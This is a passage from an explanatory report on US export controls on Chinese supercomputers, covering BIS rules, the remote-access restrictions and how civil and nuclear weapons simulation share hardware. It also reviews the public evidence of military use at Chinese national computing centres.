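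BIS confirmed this reading in 2023, when a commenter asked what it meant by "closely coupled" processor cores in a note to the definition. It replied that the cores are typically in one location and joined by a fast network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. Computers linked over long distances through the internet don't count.

The space limit excludes very few clusters of modern AI chips. Nvidia sells B300s in racks of 72, so 2,667 of them fill 38 racks. If each rack is two feet wide, four feet deep and 6.5 feet high, the racks take up about 2,000 cubic feet, or 5 percent of the permitted space. To stay outside the definition, an operator would have to spread the chips out to less than one per 15.6 cubic feet, or about three per rack instead of 72. This is possible, but it would waste most of the building and lengthen the cables between chips that need to exchange data quickly.

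### The end-use control

An end-use control restricts goods according to their intended use, whoever buys them. The control on supercomputers is in section 744.23 of the EAR, which appears online as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, last updated in February 2025. Exporters need a licence to send specified classes of chips, computers, electronic assemblies and components if they have "knowledge" that the goods are for a supercomputer in China. Under the regulations, knowledge includes being aware that this use is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking questions.

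The control covers the development, production, installation, operation, maintenance and repair of a supercomputer. It also covers parts for a component that will later go into one, such as a chip for a server. It is narrower than a listing in one respect, because an American company could still send ordinary screws without a licence to an unlisted supercomputer owner.

These conditions don't depend on what the machine calculates, and the control has no exception for science. Section 744.23 covers a 120-petaflop computer in Guangdong that only forecasts typhoons, but not a 90-petaflop computer there that models warheads. The older nuclear controls would still apply to the smaller machine if the seller knew about the warheads.

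Exporters also cannot use any of the licence exceptions that normally allow some exports without an application. BIS gave the example of replacement parts, which often qualify for an exception but never do if they are for a supercomputer in China. A commenter asked BIS to relax this rule for equipment that had reached China lawfully before October 2022. BIS refused because spare parts are so important to keeping a machine running, and wrote that it would "no longer support the use" of such equipment. A Chinese university that had broken no American rule could therefore lose its supply of American spare parts.

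BIS reviews applications for Chinese users under a presumption of denial. The 2022 rule exempted end users in China from this presumption if they had headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries. The February 2025 text has a presumption of approval for such users, unless a company from China or another restricted country holds a majority stake in them. It also allows case-by-case review when a foreign-made product that needs no licence under section 744.23 performs the same function. A Chinese weather centre's best argument for a licence may therefore be that it could buy an equivalent part elsewhere, rather than that it only studies the weather.

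Scientific purpose could still influence an individual decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed a concern about joint work on global health and the environment in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023). It said its licensing policies were flexible enough to allow some collaborations when warranted, if the parties sufficiently reduced the risk of diversion. American officials therefore judge each case, whereas an exemption would let a laboratory know in advance that it could buy.

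BIS estimated that section 744.23 would lead to only five additional licence applications a year, even though the section also covers supplies to advanced chip factories. It estimated 1,600 for the separate licence requirement on advanced AI chips, introduced in the same rule. Few machines reach the supercomputer threshold, and exporters have little reason to apply when they expect a refusal. The low estimate therefore suggests that BIS expected the control to end most such sales and did not expect to spend much time deciding which to allow.

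### Parts made outside the United States

A foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, and BIS wrote one specifically for supercomputers. For the rule to cover Phytium's hypothetical processor from Taiwan, the chip, the factory that made it or a major component of that factory would have to be the direct product of specified American technology or software. The seller would also have to know that the processor was going into a supercomputer in China. The chip would then be subject to the EAR even if it had never been in the United States, and section 744.23 would require a licence for it.

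This rule covers many chip factories because they use American tools, but it does not cover suppliers that use no American technology. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents American chip companies, complained that other governments had adopted similar lists of controlled goods but not similar controls on users and uses. Foreign competitors could therefore sell where its members could not. The association also reported that foreign customers, including some the rules did not directly affect, were avoiding American components for fear of future restrictions. Its members had an interest in looser rules, but the incentive it described is real, because a manufacturer that replaces its American tools and software also removes its products from BIS's control.

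The supercomputer product rule applies only to machines above the threshold. BIS added a wider rule, with no minimum speed, for the 28 listed organisations whose entries it revised at the same time. It marked those entries with the list's fourth footnote, so exporters call the organisations footnote 4 entities. They include the sixteen supercomputing bodies, three universities with engineering programmes, and several AI and surveillance companies, such as SenseTime and Megvii.

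Specified foreign-made goods need a licence when a footnote 4 entity is the buyer, an intermediary or the final user. They also need one when they will go into a part or piece of equipment that such an entity makes, buys or orders. These rules cover the smaller Tianhe-1A at Changsha, even though it is far too slow to count as a supercomputer under the new definition.

The rule can affect sales between two unlisted companies. For example, a trader might buy a Sugon server and add a foreign-made chip for its own customer. A commenter asked BIS about a similar case, in which the listed company neither ordered the work nor received the result. BIS answered that the supplier of the foreign part would still need a licence, because adding the part belonged to the larger process of producing the listed company's product.

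When BIS explained the footnote, it also made a more specific accusation than it had in 2021. It repeated its grounds for that year's seven listings, then wrote that the "types of computing facilities" at these organisations are used to design stealth technology, space planes, hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons. Because this statement is about types of facility, it doesn't establish that anyone designed a missile at Jinan or Wuxi.

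### Commercial data centres and quiet upgrades

BIS received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule and answered them in October 2023. Several concerned the boundary between a supercomputer and an ordinary commercial installation. One commenter objected that the threshold was easy to reach and that the rule could then block even a standard laptop used in the installation, and asked BIS to identify the items it was actually worried about. BIS replied that its definition already had clear technical limits, and it made no exception for commercial operators.

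The chip counts support the commenter's point that a data centre can easily reach the threshold, since 38 racks is a modest installation for a large AI company. BIS had also named Ethernet, the usual network in commercial data centres, as a suitable connection for a supercomputer. A Chinese company's AI cluster can therefore qualify as a supercomputer even if it only answers customers' questions.

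The rule doesn't cover equipment for a company's office network unless it helps to build or run the supercomputer. BIS's reply on stand-alone storage was confusing. In one sentence BIS described it as not a component of a computer, and in the next treated it as a component for the purposes of the rule. This matters to a supplier that sells disk storage and has no licence exception to use.

Another commenter pointed out that an owner could install a machine below the threshold and quietly enlarge it later with parts from another supplier, leaving the first supplier's end-use statement out of date. The commenter wanted BIS to publish a list of the supercomputers it had in mind. BIS promised only to keep adding supercomputer organisations to the Entity List, and said it did not expect sellers to collect a statement from every computer user in China. The 2022 rule was meant to avoid relying on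 names, but BIS still uses a list of names to warn sellers about machines they can't assess themselves.

### From China to a wider group of countries

The rule applied to Hong Kong from the start. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended it to Macau on 17 January 2023 so that a supplier could not avoid it by placing a supercomputer there, according to the agency's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule*.

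The October 2023 amendments, most of which took effect that November, extended the supercomputer controls to every country in Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. BIS counted 21 of them besides China, including Russia and Iran.

BIS was also concerned about Chinese companies that bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and ran data centres abroad. The supercomputer control depends on where the supercomputer is, so it did not cover data centres in countries without an arms embargo, such as Malaysia. BIS therefore added a separate licence requirement for advanced AI chips. It applies to any buyer that is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the chips are going. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad.

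Later amendments changed the surrounding rules more than the supercomputer control itself. In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised and clarified the 2023 rules. That December, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) made further changes for supercomputers, AI chips and chipmaking equipment. BIS amended section 744.23 again in January 2025, but the February 2025 text still has essentially the list of supercomputer activities that BIS wrote in 2022.

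In January 2025, the Biden administration in its last days also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, which left some exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance confirming that exporters still needed licences to export advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad, because that requirement predated the rule.

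Meanwhile, BIS had moved certain commercial AI chips for China itself, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review on 15 January 2026, according to *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Exporters must certify, among other things, that enough chips remain available in the United States and that a third party there has tested the goods. The change fits awkwardly with the supercomputer definition, which 1,493 H200s in one hall are enough to meet.

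### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could still avoid these controls by renting computing power from someone else's data centre. A commenter on the 2022 rule warned BIS about this, and BIS replied that it shared the concern and was considering what to do. The obstacle was its earlier position, concluded in 2009 and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporting chips to a foreign data centre required whatever licence applied to that country, but a Chinese customer could then use them remotely.

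The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. (American agencies must now call AI "super intelligence".) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also from the bureau, added section 744.24, which requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS reviews licence applications under this section case by case.

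"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,832. It takes 758 H200s or 2,404 A100s to exceed the limit, about half the number needed for a supercomputer under the double-precision test. The new measure also counts the low-precision arithmetic that the supercomputer definition ignores.

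The 2026 rule also has no volume limit. An operator must count "linked data centres" together, meaning sites that share work and data over a network as if they were a single facility. BIS's definition of a supercomputer had excluded computers connected over long distances, but three years later BIS counted some of them towards this new threshold.

The licence requirement still applies after the chips arrive. If a data centre at first serves only local customers but later provides large volumes of computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Centres that were providing such services before the rule appeared have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS calls the rule a logical extension of its existing controls. Morrison Foerster says some of the agency's statements about the legality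 of earlier arrangements are contestable, and data-centre owners can reasonably argue from the 2009 and 2014 opinions that they had complied with the law.

The same rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies in those countries with American headquarters or parents are exempt if exporters report the shipments.

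Unlike the 2022 control, section 744.24 contains an exception based on what the chips are used for. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a customer, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. A foreign data centre can therefore use thousands of advanced chips to rank videos for a Chinese company without a licence under this section, but would need one to model proteins for the same company at that scale.

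## How do science and weapons work share the same machines?

The 2022 control applies to a large Chinese computer whether it forecasts typhoons or models warheads. Both jobs simulate a moving fluid on a grid of small cells, usually in double precision, and can run on the same processors, so the control is less indiscriminate than it looks. The weapons laboratories of the United States, France and Britain write fairly openly about this overlap, and their public material is the best guide to how it works.

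### Keeping warheads without testing them

The United States carried out its last nuclear explosive test, Divider, in September 1992. Until then, its weapons laboratories had relied on theory, experiments and live tests. The country then turned to computer simulation, according to Sandia Lab News (2024), the newspaper of one of the three US weapons laboratories. In 1995 the Department of Energy founded the programme now called Advanced Simulation and Computing, which provides the laboratories' supercomputers.

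Designers had used calculation since the Manhattan Project but had always checked it against explosions. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), a study of future computing for the US nuclear programme, explains that early programs modelled a weapon in only one or two dimensions and couldn't predict its performance on their own. Designers calibrated the programs by adjusting them until they matched the results of underground tests. A calibrated program could predict the effects of small changes to a tested design, but not of large ones.

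An ageing warhead gradually comes to differ slightly from its original design. Its plutonium changes with time, manufacturers stop making some of the original materials, and replacement parts come from new production lines. Small differences can have large effects on the energy released. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bruce Goodwin, formerly of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, compared the problem to inheriting an ageing car and having to vouch for it without ever starting it.

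Without nuclear tests, engineers want programs that get the right answer from the underlying physics and depend less on calibration. These programs have to work in three dimensions, on finer grids and with fewer simplifications, so they need far more computing power. Livermore's main machine for this is El Capitan, which is ranked the second-fastest computer in the world. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that El Capitan can model weapons in fine detail and estimate the uncertainty in their performance.

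### The calculations they share

AWE, the public body that makes and maintains Britain's warheads, uses programs that solve the equations for compressible fluid flow together with those for the movement of heat, radiation or particles through a material, and for other physics such as fusion. Randewich adds in *High energy density physics at the Atomic Weapons Establishment* that these programs are worthless without data on how materials behave under extreme conditions.

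Civil scientists also use all of these ingredients.

| Calculation | Civil use | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| Fast airflow | Airliners, spacecraft returning to Earth | Hypersonic missiles, re-entering warheads |
| Radiation and heat transport | Stars, fusion energy, reactor safety | Warhead physics |
| Materials under shock and pressure | Planetary interiors, satellite shielding | Warhead ageing, armour |
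| Waves through rock | Earthquake hazard | Detection of underground nuclear tests |

Livermore's own programs cover much of this table. *Scaling El Capitan* (Hill, 2025), a talk about preparing for El Capitan, lists how much faster several of them ran after the laboratory moved them to Sierra, its previous large machine. A reactor-safety calculation ran 16 times faster, and a simulation of an earthquake on California's Hayward Fault ran 28 times faster. A simulation of a shaped charge, an explosive that focuses its energy in one direction, ran eight times faster. Shaped charges are best known for their use in anti-tank weapons, but oil companies also use them to perforate wells.

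Materials research can be just as hard to classify. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes using predictive models to find alloys that resist ageing, for use in hypersonic vehicles, space science, high-power lasers and nuclear reactors.

Fusion is perhaps where science and weapons work are most closely linked. Livermore's National Ignition Facility uses lasers to compress small capsules of fusion fuel, and the same physics might one day supply electricity. Livermore's Wallin told AFCEA, an association for defence electronics, that fusion energy would be "absolutely transformational" for the grid, but stressed that the facility works exclusively for the nuclear stockpile.

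A user can switch a supercomputer from modelling typhoons to simulating warheads by loading a different program, without any change to the hardware. The typhoon model itself can't simulate a warhead, because it contains the wrong physics and has no data on metals under pressure.

### One simulation, from equations to job

Suppose engineers want to know how air flows around a space capsule returning from orbit at 7 kilometres a second. They start from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. The equation for mass is

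∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρu) = 0

where ρ is the density of the air and u its velocity. It means that the amount of air in a small region changes only when air flows in or out. The equations for momentum and energy have a similar form, with extra terms for pressure, friction and heat.

Nobody can solve these equations exactly for a real capsule, so the program divides the space around it into small zones and calculates the flow in short time steps. A box 10 metres on each side contains one billion zones if each zone is one centimetre wide. For each zone, the program stores at least five numbers: density, energy and the three components of velocity. At eight bytes a number, that takes at least 40 gigabytes of memory.

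In the simplest methods, each time step must be shorter than the time the fastest signal takes to cross one zone, or errors grow until the result is meaningless. A signal travelling at 8 kilometres a second crosses a centimetre in 1.25 millionths of a second. At that step length, simulating a hundredth of a second, during which the air passes through the box seven times, takes 8,000 steps. The program updates a billion zones at each step, for a total of eight trillion updates.

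Hill reports that a Livermore fluid-mixing calculation with 97.5 billion zones needed 0.24 seconds per step on 2,048 nodes of El Capitan, which works out at about 200 million zones per node per second. At that rate, 256 nodes would finish the capsule calculation in under three minutes.

However, one-centimetre zones are too coarse to capture the thin layer of hot gas beside the heat shield. With two-millimetre zones, the box contains 125 times as many zones and each time step must be five times shorter, so the calculation takes 625 times as long, or about 27 hours. In general, dividing the zone size by n multiplies the work by n⁴. Engineers avoid some of this extra work by using small zones only where the flow changes sharply, but the fourth-power growth is the main reason users can use the full capacity of any computer they get.

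The engineers then submit the calculation as a job. In March 2025, an ordinary job on Tuolumne, El Capitan's smaller sister machine for open science, could use up to 256 nodes for up to 12 hours (England, Tomaschke and Futral, 2025, *El Capitan Systems*). The 27-hour calculation would therefore need three runs, with the second and third restarting from saved results.

### What the operator sees

The operator can see the program's name as well as the usual log of accounts, nodes and hours. Monitoring software can also show each job's memory use, processor load and the amount of data it writes. *CEA Supercomputing Complex Site Update* (Wiber, 2025) describes such a system at the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA). It gathers information from across the computing centre in one database, analyses running jobs and can act automatically through an AI-based platform called Kraken.

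An experienced operator could learn a good deal from this, because training a neural network and simulating a fluid, for example, usually produce different patterns of arithmetic, memory use and network traffic. But the operator may not be able to tell from these patterns which object the fluid is flowing around. The capsule's shape is in an input file, and if a user replaced it with the shape of a warhead's re-entry body, the numbers of zones, steps, nodes and hours could stay the same.

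Administrators can usually open files on their own machines, but they would still need to understand what the files describe. A specialist might notice a slender cone, but university researchers simulate cones too, because cones are a standard test shape for high-speed flow. Engineers also often write their inputs as ratios, such as speed relative to the speed of sound, so the file may not include the object's true size.

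In one of Hill's examples, Livermore used 250 billion zones on 2,048 nodes to simulate a tin particle striking a tin surface at hypersonic speed. A researcher studying how debris damages satellites might submit a very similar job, so someone who knew the program, the size of the job and both materials would still have to ask the user what it was for.

### What is different about weapons work

The data are usually the most sensitive part of a warhead simulation. They include secret dimensions and materials, as well as the results of past nuclear tests, which help calibrate the program. A simulation also needs tables that give, for instance, a metal's pressure at each density and temperature. On a shared machine, such a table would look like any other large file. Civil researchers publish many of these tables, but Randewich notes that data for the conditions inside a warhead are particularly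 hard to obtain.

The programs also differ, though the distinction is less clear. Weapons laboratories keep some programs classified and develop others partly in the open. Newswise's *LLNL debuts trio of systems on new TOP500 list* describes RZAdams, an unclassified Livermore machine with the same type of nodes as El Capitan. Staff from the three weapons laboratories used it to develop and test some of the applications and libraries intended for El Capitan. Finding such a program on an unclassified machine would therefore not prove that anyone had simulated a warhead there.

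The user's identity is often a better clue to a job's purpose, because a job from a weapons institute deserves more suspicion than one from a weather service. It isn't conclusive either, since weapons scientists also publish ordinary research and a university partner can submit a job on their behalf.

The clearest difference between scientific and weapons computing is the network each uses. Laboratories run classified jobs on computers cut off from the internet and open only to users with security clearance. But a laboratory can move a machine from one network to another. England and colleagues told users that El Capitan would begin moving to Livermore's secure facility on 17 March 2025 and that its storage would start empty. Until then it had been available for unclassified work. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the formal test of the machine's readiness required staff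 to demonstrate at least three unclassified applications.

El Capitan followed an established pattern. Sequoia, an earlier 20-petaflop machine at Livermore, ran open science before it switched entirely to classified work, according to R&D World. At Los Alamos, the Venado computer moved to a classified network in 2025. By that August it was running OpenAI's o3 model for researchers at all three weapons laboratories, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The open science done on these machines was therefore not a reliable guide to how they would be used a year later.

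### El Capitan and its open sister

El Capitan and Tuolumne show how one laboratory can serve both scientific and weapons users. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2024), which oversees the US weapons laboratories, announced that El Capitan was then the world's most powerful supercomputer. Tuolumne has the same basic design and runs at 288 petaflops, about a tenth of El Capitan's speed.

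Livermore scientists compete each year for time on Tuolumne and the laboratory's other unclassified machines. The 2025 round awarded more than five million node-hours, according to *Computing Grand Challenge Program for Open Science* (Hill, Pankajakshan et al.). The largest awards were for up to 200,000 node-hours each, enough for about 28 runs of the finer capsule simulation. One went to modelling the atmospheres of distant planets, for use with the James Webb Space Telescope, and another to studying how defects multiply in metals.

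"Open" in this programme means unclassified, which is broader than "civilian". Smaller awards went to research on dense plasmas, nuclear fission in astrophysics and countermeasures against biological and chemical weapons. Reviewers judge proposals on scientific merit and on how well they fit the laboratory's strategy. A foreign government reading the list would see a nuclear weapons laboratory choosing research on plasmas and fission for its open machine, although most of these projects may well be what their titles suggest.

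Some military supercomputers also have civilian users. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) Program* mentions that university students get access to the weapons programme's supercomputers. Chinese officials could point to this in response to American officials' complaints about military users at Chinese civilian centres.

Hardware barely helps distinguish weapons computers from civilian ones. The sixth-fastest computer in the June 2026 ranking belongs to Eni, an Italian oil and gas company. TOP500 lists it as the same Hewlett Packard Enterprise model as El Capitan, with the same AMD processors and type of network. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Road to El Capitan* calls Frontier, a civilian computer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, El Capitan's sibling. El Capitan is a weapons computer because of its owner, users and data.

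### France and Britain

France's CEA runs four computing centres, both civil and military, in two facilities on one site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. One centre serves the CEA's weapons division, one serves defence companies, one serves industry in general and one serves public research. Wiber says that a single team designs the facilities, helps to design the computers and operates them.

The weapons division's machine, EXA1, has two parts, with peaks of 180 and 36 petaflops. The research centre has the 22-petaflop Joliot-Curie and in October 2025 was preparing for Alice Recoque, an open exaflop machine due in 2026. Alice Recoque would be about five times as fast as the weapons computer next door, so the larger machine would do the less secret work.

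The CEA says its Simulation programme, which France set up to maintain warheads without tests, helped to start the civilian computing campus beside the defence site. Money and skills for weapons simulation thus helped to build one of Europe's main centres for open science.

The shared industrial centre in France serves 23 French companies, some of which had a growing number of confidential jobs that its rules didn't allow. The CEA therefore built a separate secure centre for defence companies. It opened at the end of 2022 and had four industrial partners by 2025. Other shared centres with aerospace customers probably face similar demand, whether or not they can afford a second machine.

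Britain mainly keeps weapons computing and academic computing at separate institutions. AWE has its own supercomputers, while universities such as Edinburgh and Bristol host major research machines. The War Zone's *How The U.K. Will Test Its New Nuclear Warhead* quotes a government document saying that AWE's newest computer, Valiant, will check the design, performance and reliability of the next British warhead without a detonation. AWE does share some experimental equipment, including its Orion laser, which British academics and American weapons laboratories also use. Britain and France jointly run EPURE, a facility in France that X-rays materials under extreme pressure.

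| Country | Weapons computing | Open science | Main separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | El Capitan | Tuolumne | Different networks at one laboratory |
| France | EXA1 | Joliot-Curie, then Alice Recoque | Different facilities, with one site and one team |
| Britain | Valiant | University machines | Different institutions and sites |

These arrangements exist to protect secrets. Nobody designed them to convince a foreign government that the open machines are free of weapons work, but they do give an outsider some reason to believe it. A state with its own secure machine has little need to put its most secret data on one that foreign students can log in to, and doing so would endanger the data.

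That argument applies only to classified work. A weapons laboratory can still use an open machine, without secret data, to test parts of a program, study a material or train its staff. An outsider also can't check from a distance which network a computer is on, so the British arrangement is more reassuring than the American one only to someone who already believes Britain's account of it. The published American allegations don't cover whether China keeps a comparable separation, so evidence about who actually uses the Chinese centres matters.

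### How much computing does weapons work need?

A sceptic could argue that keeping exaflop machines from China would do little to limit its arsenal. The Manhattan Project produced working bombs with the calculating equipment of the 1940s, and American designers created the present stockpile on computers far slower than those in any modern data centre.

Some of Livermore's recent purchases support this objection. Nextgov's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the laboratory put Lynx, a cluster of 952 nodes, to work on the stockpile and other national security tasks. A Livermore cluster with the same new type of network, almost certainly Lynx, ranks 297th in the world on the TOP500 list. Its peak speed is 6.45 petaflops, about 6 percent of what a Chinese machine would need to count as a supercomputer under the American rule.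 Sequoia, once the fastest computer in the world, would not have counted either, with 20 petaflops.

The sceptic's history leaves out the tests, which let early designers use crude programs and correct them after exploding a device. Hill says the laboratories now want so much more computing power for better physics, finer three-dimensional grids and very large numbers of runs.

The physics alone can greatly change how much computing time a simulation needs. In one of Hill's benchmarks, a simulated fusion capsule took 110 seconds on El Capitan, of which the movement of radiation took 96 and fluid flow only three. The space-capsule calculation includes only flow, so it is a poor guide to the time needed to simulate fusion or a warhead.

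A three-dimensional simulation can be too large to run at all. The National Academies report that a single very large weapons calculation can occupy an exascale machine for weeks or months. If run time depended only on peak speed, a job that took El Capitan a month would take Tianhe-2, one of the machines in the 2015 nuclear allegation, more than four years. The job might also not fit in Tianhe-2's memory.

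The third reason is that engineers never know a material's exact strength or a part's exact dimensions, so they repeat a simulation many times with slightly different values to see how much the results vary. Hill's 97.5-billion-zone calculation was the largest Sierra could run in 2018. El Capitan can complete it twice as fast on half as many nodes, so Livermore can now treat it as one run among many. In a fusion project called ICECap, the laboratory is using AI to choose new capsule designs and automate millions of simulations.

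These claims come largely from laboratories that want larger computers, and the National Academies committee relied partly on their briefings. The committee did not say what speed would be enough, and wrote that the speed needed depends on the goal. Laboratories routinely run calculations that compare different assumptions with experiments, but no existing machine can simulate every relevant detail.

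A state may need only a modest machine and good records to maintain or copy a warhead design it has already tested, but an exascale computer is much more useful for fielding a substantially new warhead without testing. China has less test data than the United States, with 45 known nuclear tests against more than a thousand. That gives Chinese designers a stronger reason to simulate, but also fewer results to check their programs against. No treaty stops a state from flying hypersonic missiles, so simulating them mostly saves time and money on wind tunnels and test flights.

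The two most demanding kinds of work also need different hardware. A single enormous calculation needs one enormous machine because its zones constantly exchange data. A thousand separate runs can be spread over ten smaller machines in ten cities, and each operator would see only a hundred medium-sized jobs.

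## What does the public record show of military use at the Chinese centres?

The strongest public evidence of military work at a Chinese national centre is a few gigabytes of files that appeared online in February 2026. Analysts who examined them think they came from the Tianjin centre, and one document is a test report on a bunker-busting bomb. Nobody has publicly proved where the files came from. For the other centres, the record consists mainly of American allegations and of links to the military through builders, founders and former employers, which are weak evidence of who runs jobs there.

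Who built a supercomputer is weak evidence of how it is used. The oil company Eni bought the same model as El Capitan, which the United States uses for nuclear weapons work, but the purchase does not suggest that Eni designs warheads. Likewise, a Tianhe or Sunway machine at a Chinese university does not by itself show military use. NUDT's involvement is more suggestive than a commercial manufacturer's, because NUDT belongs to the armed forces and has its own researchers who need computing time.

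### Founders and builders

NUDT's president in 2021 and the previous one were both generals, according to The Washington Post's *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology* (2021), which the University of Colorado Boulder (2021) republished in an updated version. The Post also called the Tianjin centre a laboratory run by NUDT. The centre's own website describes a smaller role for NUDT, in a project it built jointly with the Binhai New Area government, according to Fliegerfaust's *Tianjin supercomputer breach* (2026). The difference matters because a co-founder may not have the operator's power to decide who gets time at the centre.

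It is clearer who runs the Guangzhou centre. Sun Yat-sen University operates and manages it, according to *Supercomputing star* (Li, 2019), a profile of the centre's director. NUDT was still a co-founder, and it supplied both Tianhe-2A and, in 2012, a much smaller Tianhe-1A system, according to TOP500. When Tianhe-2 first led the world ranking in 2013, NUDT held a press conference with the city and the university. Guangzhou Daily highlighted gene sequencing and the design of new cars as uses for the machine.

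NUDT's researchers have probably used the centres, since an organisation that helps to found a centre and supplies its computer can reasonably ask for computing time. But military users don't always run jobs for military purposes. NUDT's engineers might be testing a new compiler or file system for the Tianhe line, as any manufacturer would.

The Tianjin centre also helped to found the chip company Phytium in August 2014, with the city government and China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned conglomerate, according to business records that the Post consulted. A Chinese evening newspaper reported in 2017 that NUDT had developed the Phytium chips and the Kylin operating system in Tianhe-1, and the centre's head of applications said that an upgraded Phytium chip had gone into Tianhe-2. The centre therefore helped to turn a military university's designs into commercial products. This is an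 example of military-civil fusion, but it doesn't involve running military jobs on the centre's supercomputer.

The Wuxi and Jinan centres are tied to the military through the Sunway line of supercomputers. In 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed the Jiangnan Institute under the General Staff's 56th Research Institute. That description was out of date, because China had abolished the General Staff Department when it reorganised its armed forces in early 2016, but the Jiangnan Institute presumably passed to another military body. BIS did not say that the Jiangnan Institute runs or uses the Wuxi centre.

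The Zhengzhou and Chengdu centres have a weaker tie to the military, through Sugon, a commercial manufacturer that BIS says has military customers.

### Lu Yutong's career

Lu Yutong directs the Guangzhou and Shenzhen centres and spent the first part of her career at NUDT. The magazine Women of China describes how she visited NUDT's Yinhe-1, China's first supercomputer, as a high-school student in 1983 and later enrolled at the university. She took all three degrees there, according to SupercomputingAsia's *Prof. Lu Yutong*. In her fourth year she helped test the system for the next machine, Yinhe-2, and after graduating she worked on several more Yinhe computers.

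She became director of NUDT's System Software Laboratory and one of the leading designers of Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, the two machines in the 2015 nuclear allegation. Sources differ on her exact title. SupercomputingAsia calls her "Director Designer" of both, while the American supercomputing conference SC18 called her deputy chief designer of the Tianhe project.

Li reports that she transferred to the Guangzhou centre in 2016, a year after the United States listed it. She may have kept a post at NUDT for some time afterwards. The *Contributor Index* of ISC High Performance, a German conference whose programme she chaired in 2019, lists her as a professor at both Sun Yat-sen University and NUDT. Her biographies for SC18 in 2018 and SC21 in 2021 name only Sun Yat-sen as her employer. Speakers often reuse old biographies, so the double appointment is uncertain.

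By February 2025 she was also directing the Shenzhen centre, according to insideHPC's *ISC 2025* (2025). Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) confirms that she held both posts in July 2026.

Neither Women of China nor SupercomputingAsia mentions a military rank, and a professor at a military university need not be an officer. Her career shows that the Guangzhou and Shenzhen centres draw on expertise from NUDT, and she presumably still has colleagues there. But it is poor evidence of who uses the centres, because a purely civilian centre might well have hired her too. People of her generation had very few places in China to learn to design a world-leading supercomputer, and Lu told Li that the teams number only a few hundred people.

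### Phytium chips and hypersonic research

The Post published its investigation on 7 April 2021, the day before the listing of Phytium and six other bodies took effect. It described a supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center (CARDC) that simulates the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. CARDC is in Mianyang, a centre of nuclear weapons research in Sichuan. CARDC says it has 18 wind tunnels. Its director at the time, Fan Zhaolin, was a major general who appeared on its website in civilian clothes. The United States put CARDC on the Entity List in 1999 for contributing to the spread of missiles.

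The evidence in the Post's article varies in quality. The best comes from CARDC's own scientists, who wrote in 2018 and 2019 papers about their supercomputer that they had run their calculations on Phytium's 1500 and 2000 series chips. Their account places Phytium's chips inside a military institute, and they had no obvious reason to invent it. But the papers do not discuss hypersonic weapons. For the link to those weapons, the Post relied on former American officials and Western analysts, many of whom spoke anonymously.

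Their account is plausible. Tai Ming Cheung, who studies the Chinese defence industry at the University of California, San Diego, called CARDC "a beating heart of Chinese hypersonic research and development." Iain Boyd of the University of Colorado said designers have to analyse hundreds or thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag, which would cost too much to test physically. Without supercomputers, he said, the work could take a decade. An institute with CARDC's mission would probably use a large computer for this work if it had one.

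Phytium and CARDC did not respond to the Post. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which manufactured the chips, said it was not aware of making any product for the military use the Post described. Alchip, the Taiwanese company that handled the final stage of design, said Phytium had signed an agreement that the chips were not for military use and had told Alchip its customers were civilians. CARDC's published papers are hard to reconcile with these assurances, unless Phytium counted CARDC as a civilian customer or didn't know where its chips ended up.

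The computer in the article is at CARDC, not at a national centre. CARDC unveiled it in May 2016 as a "petascale" machine, meaning one that can perform at least a quadrillion operations a second (the Post mistakenly says a trillion). The investigation therefore documents a military computer with chips from a company that the Tianjin centre helped to found, but not military jobs at Tianjin.

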